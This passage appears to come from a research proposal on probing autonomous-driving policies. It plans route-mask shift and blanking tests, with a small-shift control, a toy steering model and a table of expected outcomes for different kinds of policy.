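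The changes should include a control that is too small to matter. Gao and colleagues turned cars by 4 degrees at junctions, which caused 22 failures in 88 runs on the more vulnerable side for each policy. As a control, they moved the car by 5 cm instead. This caused one failure in 176 runs, so the turn failures weren't simply due to interfering with the drive. A one-pixel shift could be the control for the mask test.

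The main test would move the whole route mask one lane to the left, which is 17 or 18 pixels in the Roach-style image these policies use. In the toy policy with two steering inputs, any weight above one half on the route makes the car complete the lane change, so the result would show which input has more weight, but not how much more.

Shifting the mask by half a lane, or 1.75 m, puts its middle on a lane marking and gives a finer measure. The toy policy then settles 1.75 × a metres from the centre of its lane, where a is its weight on the route. With a weight of 0.6 it ends up 1.05 m off centre, and with a weight of 1 it drives on the marking. A real network won't follow this formula exactly, but the car's final position would give a rough estimate of how strongly the mask affects its steering.

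The researchers would then move the mask back to its correct position and blank it. Finally, they would restore the mask and blank the lane markings. The table shows what to expect from three kinds of policy.

| Change | Steers by the mask | Steers by the markings | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask moved one lane | Changes lane | Returns to its lane centre | Changes lane or stops partway |
| Mask moved half a lane | Drives on the marking | Returns to its lane centre | Settles in between |
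| Mask blank | Drifts or stops | Returns to its lane centre | Returns more slowly |
| Markings blank | Returns to its lane centre | Drifts or stops | Returns more slowly |

If these policies fail with a blank mask, it might be only because they have never seen one. CaRL's final version should pass this test, since a blank mask is normal for it, and that would at least confirm that the road and the software allow a policy to pass. If the smaller policies also kept their lane, they must have learned to find it without the mask.

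Blanking the markings could give a clearer answer. If the car drove exactly as before, even though the image was unfamiliar, the markings probably had little influence while the mask was there. If the half-lane shift also left the car driving on the marking, that would strongly support Jaeger and colleagues' explanation. If the car instead stayed near the centre of its lane in both mask-shift tests, the policy would be steering by the road in the image, and the crashes at planned lane changes would need another explanation.

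Following a mask into the next lane isn't always a mistake, because the car may need that lane for a later exit. The one-lane shift therefore needs a second run with another vehicle alongside, in the lane the mask now covers. A policy that moves over anyway shows the behavior that would cause collisions at fixed lane changes. If the policy waits until the vehicle has passed, it is following the route only when traffic allows. Hiding the route between intersections would then remove useful warning of exits without making lane changes much safer.
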